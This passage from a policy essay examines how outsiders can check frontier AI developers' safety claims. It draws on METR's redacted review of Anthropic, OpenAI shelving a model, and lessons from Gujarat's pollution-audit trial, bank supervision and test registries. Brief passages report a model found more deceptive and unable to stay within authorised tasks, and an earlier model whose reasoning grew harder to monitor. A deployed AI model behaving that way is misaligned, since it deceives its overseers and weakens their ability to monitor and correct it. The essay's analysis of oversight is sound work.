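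The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie, but it left out the uncertainty. As a hypothetical example, if a company's best estimate is 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 43%. The chance would be lower if, like Anthropic, the company thought its estimate was probably too high. Readers told only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably assume the company was much more certain that the figure was below two. The difference matters when a threshold decides what a company must do next. Small, defensible choices like this can add up, though one sentence is far too little evidence to show a pattern at Anthropic.

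On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company had therefore reached much the same conclusion as METR within a week, through different reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have said so then without METR's review.

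### Redactions and Parliament's request

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say when a finding depended on something redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

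This is much better than silent editing, since readers know where evidence is missing. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. A competent evaluator's summary loses little when the evidence points clearly one way, but when experts could read it differently, outsiders need the evidence itself to know how much of the conclusion is METR's judgement. Cotra had argued in September that publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

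The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, head of the company's British and Irish business, refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

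Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He pointed out that Anthropic had given reasons not to publish the material, and that the committee could read it without publishing it. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, and MPs would need expert help to interpret the data. But the refusal means that no public body in Britain can check the work of an evaluator the company chose. In the United States, Mowshowitz has supported a call for Congress to subpoena the company, which would not require its agreement.

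### OpenAI shelves a model

Companies sometimes act on bad results from tests that nobody forced them to run. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters covered the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

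OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a highly competitive market because of a kind of test that outsiders are poorly placed to run. This is evidence that a developer's own tests are not only for show. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. German banks, by contrast, reported lower risks on the loans where a low estimate saved them capital.

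One cancelled launch cannot show where OpenAI sets its threshold for release, though, or how many models have narrowly met it. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, despite finding that monitoring its reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said that it would not accept any further loss of monitoring.

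The two decisions are consistent. If alignment is the main safeguard, a model that does badly on alignment tests should not be released. But OpenAI itself decided that alignment was an adequate substitute for monitoring, designed or chose the tests, and set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. It then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, an outsider would need to compare both models' full results against the same standard.

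### What expertise does and does not justify

There is a good argument that nothing else would have worked so far. There was no settled way to measure some of the worst risks, so a legislature that wrote detailed tests into law in 2025 would probably have chosen poor ones. Developers had the models, the training records and many of the people who understood them. Requiring developers to publish their plans allowed California to get a law into force quickly enough for other states to copy it. OpenAI's tests stopped a launch, and METR's criticism exposed faults that Anthropic was expected to correct. Singer and colleagues hope that the evidence produced this way will help governments write better rules later.

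The same events also support the opposite view, that developers are judging themselves. OpenAI set the standard that its own model had to meet. Anthropic picked its evaluators, could refuse their requests and decided how much of their evidence the public would see. Martino Lena argues that safety relies on companies' good faith where it ought to rely on regulators, and that companies' incentives may favour safety only by luck.

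Developers' expertise is a strong reason to have them run the tests and write the safety argument, but not to let them decide who may read the results. A small METR team found the gap between Anthropic's public and private statements by reading the company's own documents. AISI also has skilled evaluators and could probably have made the same comparison if it had the private report. A regulator using legal powers might get less candid help than an invited reviewer, since companies under compulsion tend to answer narrowly, but it would still have seen both versions of the sentence.

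METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research also did not test the hardest situation, in which the reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, because METR agreed both times that the catastrophic risk was low. Had it disagreed, METR could have published a warning, subject to redactions, but could not have stopped the company. AISI would have been in the same position. The EU's AI Office could have requested corrective measures once the model was on the European market, but its powers would have been open to dispute while the model stayed inside the company.

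## What makes outside checking work?

Outside checkers report more honestly when the firm does not choose or pay them and someone else repeats part of their work. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in India showed this for measurements that an outsider can repeat. The evidence for other remedies is weaker, and none solves every problem. For example, officials may be well paid but never hear about a developer's failed tests, and an honest auditor achieves little if the regulator never acts on bad results.

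### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which the plants chose and paid. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's Pollution Control Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

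Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different system at 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, four things changed in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
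3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the old system hid many violations. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, they overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 points under the new system, a fall of roughly 80%.

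Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, puts the overall reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

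The share of readings within the limits barely changed, though, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and remained well above the limits. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the Board punished large violations far more often. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so in under 10%. If the regulator had never punished anyone, reports would probably still have become more accurate, but pollution would not have fallen.

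The trial cannshow how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing results if nobody re-checked their work, and an auditor who wanted repeat business would still gain from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, and they tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300.

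### How audit reform can fail

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. A regulator could rotate the re-checkers too, or occasionally test them with a sample whose contents it already knows.

Auditors with good reputations can also cause problems. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that some auditors in Gujarat's old market performed well and that their client plants incurred fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that these auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator. The evidence is imprecise, and cleaner plants may simply have hired better auditors. But if a field has only two or three trusted evaluators, their approval is worth a lot to a developer, and they may be tempted to exploit that.

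Gujarat adopted the main reforms in 2015. Its guidelines require random assignment and double-checking, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, so officials cannot steer a plant towards a friendly one. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price, so none can offer more for a better report.

India's national rules are less clear. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They require "a random assignment method" but leave audit fees to later guidelines. Another clause lists audits that an auditor undertakes "upon assignment by the project proponent", the firm behind the project. If firms can use that clause for compulsory audits, they will again choose their own auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*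 also argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### When there is no agreed measurement

The trial depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. The colleges sampled the same outlet using the same methods, so a large difference was good evidence that the auditor had got it wrong. Frontier AI often lacks such a measurement. Two honest evaluators can score the same model differently just because they count its refusals differently. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker would encourage both to count refusals the same way, even if that way was wrong, and would reward them for missing the same problems.

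Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally would stop a developer from hiring the evaluator most likely to approve its model, even if experts still disagreed about what to test. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be a good place to try both.

Random re-checks are less likely to catch a dishonest evaluator when there are few developers. If each plant has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies the reports on ten plants has an 89% chance of at least one being re-checked, while an evaluator with a single client faces only a 20% chance. A regulator with three developers should therefore re-check every evaluation, which it could probably afford if it could find a second qualified team. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields,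 although longer assignments give auditors more time to grow close to the firms they check.

### Continuous supervision

An auditor visits on set dates and mostly examines what the firm has prepared. Under supervision, officials oversee a firm continuously, with wide access to its information and discretion over what to ask of it. A supervisor who attends meetings and reads internal reports can learn what to ask for, which the tobacco investigators did not know. Supervision can also cover models that a company uses only internally.

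Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Developers would file regular reports, and supervisors could then request more, interview staff and observe meetings. At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Wills thinks this suits a field where the worst risks are still speculative, because the government can learn about them before it writes rigid rules.

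In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can meet the goal, supervision can, and the goal matters enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The hardest to establish is that nothing else would work, because governments have barely tried the alternatives.

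Another experiment in Gujarat provides some support for giving officials discretion. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the Board chose where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. An inspection the Board chose cut pollution by an estimated three times as much as a random one. The paper also found that the Board had poor information about which plants polluted, so its inspectors were making good use of the little they knew.

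The closest evidence from banking is also encouraging. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts that were not among the largest there. The banks that got extra attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and they grew no more slowly.

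But supervisors can see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses or done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Supervisors can also miss a problem altogether. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant, but those at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's steel lid, which workers discovered in 2002.

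Supervision is expensive, but a new technology with few developers may need only a small team. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest American banking groups. At that rate, three AI developers would need 45 to 60 supervisors. METR used the equivalent of fewer than three people for its autumn review of Anthropic.

### Stopping supervisors from becoming too close

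Capture is a greater danger with supervision than with most other remedies, because supervisors spend years with the same firm, have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret. Wills is particularly concerned that they may become too deferential when firms can pay far more than the government. His longer paper lists safeguards from other industries, including:

- moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years;
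- making them wait several years before working for a firm they supervised;
- doing more of the work away from the firm's offices;
- asking every firm the same question at the same time;
- having another body review the supervisors' work;
- appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

Rotating supervisors sacrifices some expertise. If a supervisor needs a year to understand a developer, a team whose members move every five years has about a fifth of its staff still learning at any time. Moving them every two years would raise that to half. A long wait before taking an industry job may deter the best candidates from becoming supervisors, especially if only three companies employ people with their skills.

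Asking every developer the same question looks like the most efficient check, because it needs no extra staff. It works like the comparison of banks' estimates for the same borrower. Both methods miss optimism that all the respondents share, so somebody outside the industry still has to challenge the developers' answers.

*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how supervision might work. In it, 10 to 12 federal examiners work permanently alongside an invented company, Unicorn AI. Before Unicorn uses a new model internally, a separate team from a national laboratory runs tests on it that the company has never seen. Because these testers test models from all the developers, they do not depend on a good relationship with any one of them. Unicorn also reports every quarter how much of its research it has automated, and the examiners file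 their own estimate, so a wide gap between the two would prompt questions.

Separating the examiners from the testers is a sensible protection, but two details of the scenario could weaken it. First, Unicorn may go ahead if the testers find nothing within 30 days and get no extension, so a short-staffed team would approve models by default. Second, when the testers find a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks, the company and the regulator agree on a remedy without the public hearing of it, so outsiders could not tell whether the remedy was adequate or the regulator had been too lenient.

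### Paying for expertise

Every remedy that relies on officials' judgement needs officials who understand the technology. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Fifty of them would cost $50 million a year. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn $1 million a year.

He therefore proposes a private body, overseen by a government agency, that would write and enforce rules for frontier developers. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers in this way. The new body would have its own permanent staff and borrow experts from companies to keep its knowledge current. If it failed to write an adequate rule, the agency could write one itself. In July 2026 Thomas reported that the White House was reviewing a similar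 proposal.

Much depends on who controls the board. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber those from industry by two or three, which is close to FINRA's balance of 12 to 10. But each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. Industry could therefore block anyone it considered too tough, and over time the independent majority might consist mostly of people developers found acceptable.

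Pay may also matter less than Thomas suggests. Britain's AISI has recruited well despite lower salaries, perhaps because the work gives staff access to unreleased models and some influence over policy. It is less certain whether they will stay. A government could also match industry pay for a few specialists without raising it for everyone.

Secondments, in which a company's staff work temporarily for the regulator, are a quicker way to get expertise. They bring in tacit knowledge, but secondees may be assessing the work of their past and future colleagues. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes mixed evidence on movement between regulators and industry. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. Others find that commissioners who later join an industry become more supportive of it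 in their last year in office. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping secondees away from their own employer's case and having them train permanent staff.

Industry can fund a regulator without controlling it, as Gujarat's fixed fees show, but this depends on how the funding is arranged. Drug companies' fees fund a large part of the FDA's drug reviews. Von Knebel reports that approvals became faster and that more drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. The fees came with target times for reviews, so haste may have done more harm than dependence on the money. Thomas proposes a levy on providers of computing power, which would spread the cost and give each developer less influence over the budget. Google would have more influence than most developers because it also provides computing power.

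### A laboratory of its own

A regulator with a laboratory can produce its own evidence as well as review the developer's. HSE has one at Buxton in Derbyshire, where its scientists can set off large fires and explosions and examine equipment after accidents. For the platform converted to produce hydrogen, HSE could build part of the layout and burn hydrogen in it to see how a fire spreads. The results would be new to the operator too, so a laboratory can reduce uncertainty that would remain even if the two sides shared their documents.

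A laboratory is useful only if its scientists know what to test, and the FDA's chemists did not know what to look for when they studied cigarettes. AISI is the closest thing Britain has to a public laboratory for frontier AI, but it can test only the models that companies give it.

Laboratories also need income. The Building Research Establishment belonged to the British government until 1997, but when it ran the misleading test of Celotex's insulation in 2014, it was a private body that manufacturers paid to test their products. HSE's laboratory also does paid work for industry, which keeps its scientists familiar with current technology but could make them reluctant to upset a good customer. It would be safer for the regulator to fund any test on which an approval depends and recover the cost through a general levy.

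### Publishing safety cases and registering tests

Publishing a safety case lets outside experts look for faults that officials have missed, which Steinzor found impossible under Britain's confidential offshore regime. It also lets them see what the regulator has accepted. Much of a safety case can be published without exposing secrets. For example, the designers of the EPR reactor put most of their British safety submission online, left out commercially and militarily sensitive material, and invited comments.

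Some evidence suggests that publicity affects regulators as well as firms. Since 2017 the Indian state of Maharashtra has published ratings of large industrial plants, from five stars for the cleanest to one for the dirtiest. According to J-PAL, early results suggested that publishing a plant's rating made the regulator more likely to send the plant a legally enforceable notice. Officials may find it harder to ignore a one-star plant when everybody can see its rating.

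A 500-page safety case is much harder to understand than a star rating, so publishing it will achieve little unless someone has the time and knowledge to read it. The regulator could help by publishing its reasons for accepting the case. According to von Knebel, Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they received on a proposed rule, with the reason for accepting or rejecting each one. A similar table of objections to a safety case would show whether the regulator had considered a problem or missed it.

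Test registration addresses selective reporting, which made a single pass almost worthless when the developer could have picked it from up to four undisclosed tests. Before running a test, the developer records what the test will measure, how the result will be scored and what would count as failure. The regulator can then see which results are missing.

Medicine has used this method for more than 20 years. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by the same government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration began, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Registration stopped researchers from measuring many outcomes and choosing a favourable one to emphasise. It may not explain the whole drop, because better standard care may have made the benefits of new treatments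 harder to show.

A developer could get around a registry by running a test beforehand and registering it only once it knows the model will pass. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, but a developer can run a software test privately in an afternoon. The developer could also register a test so vaguely that almost any result would count as success. To prevent both, officials would need to approve the wording and inspect computer logs for earlier runs, or use tests that the developer has not seen.

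### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee can reveal a hidden test that no auditor thought to ask about. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the main financial regulator did. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. A likely reason is that the government pays for much of American health care, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers.

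In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said that the company had retaliated by firing them, pressing them to leave or sharply changing their duties. A law against retaliation may not be enough in an industry with three employers, because the other two can quietly decline to hire someone known for going to the authorities. Rewards would help, and so would a secure channel to officials who understand the technology well enough to recognise an important report. Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off a developer's evaluations. They would be personally accountable for what they signed and have a professional standing that did not depend on their employer.

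Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate concealment, such as Arconic's failure to disclose its fire tests. They do little about risks that nobody at the firm has noticed, or about routines that filter out bad news.

### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed giving a public-interest group a formal part in regulation. The group would see everything the regulator saw, take part in negotiations with the firm and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. They reasoned that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. Officials who deal with a firm for years and have wide discretion can solve problems with it informally, but they can also do it favours. Involving a third party makes favours harder to grant while preserving the cooperation.

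The group might be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete to replace it. For example, a trade union might represent workers on an oil platform until they chose a different union. It is less obvious who should speak for the public on frontier AI. A group could also be so hostile that firms stopped sharing anything beyond what the law required.

Experience suggests that outsiders with a formal role also need sufficient numbers, funding and access to information. Von Knebel cites the European Union's expert group on AI ethics, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped its proposed "red lines" against uses such as autonomous weapons. The Canada Energy Regulator does better on funding, paying individuals and non-profit groups outside the industry to prepare evidence and take part in hearings. Access may be the hardest to secure, since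 Anthropic would not give METR's unredacted report even to a committee of MPs.

No study comparable to the Gujarat trial has measured whether a third party reduces capture. The offshore industry has the longest relevant experience, because British law gives platform workers elected safety representatives. The workers know how the plant runs from day to day, and they have a reason to object because they would be the first to die in a fire. Employees of an AI developer have similar knowledge, but many own shares in the company, and any harm would fall on everyone else as well as on them.

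### Costs, speed and gaps

The ratings below are rough judgements for a technology with about three developers. Cost means the combined cost to government and firms, and speed means how soon the remedy could make a difference once a law allowed it.

| Remedy | Gap it closes | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks | The checker depends on the firm for work | Low to medium | About a year |
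| Continuous supervision | Officials do not know what to ask, or see only released products | High | Several years |
| Higher pay and secondments | Officials cannot judge the argument | Medium | Months for secondments, years for permanent staff |
| A public laboratory | All the evidence comes from the developer, or nobody has any | High | Several years |
| Publishing safety cases | Outsiders cannot see faults or favours | Low | Months |
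| Registering tests | The developer discloses only its passes | Low | Months |
| Protecting whistleblowers | The firm conceals what it knows | Low | Unpredictable |
| A seat for workers or a public-interest group | The regulator and the firm settle matters alone | Low to medium | About a year |

The cheap remedies partly depend on the expensive ones. Officials cannot enforce a test registry unless they can see the developer's logs and have staff who can read them. An evaluator assigned at random is no better than one the developer hired if the developer can still refuse the evaluator's requests. A government could start a registry and a whistleblower channel within months, but it would need to begin recruiting experts at the same time so that someone can recognise badly designed tests in the registry.
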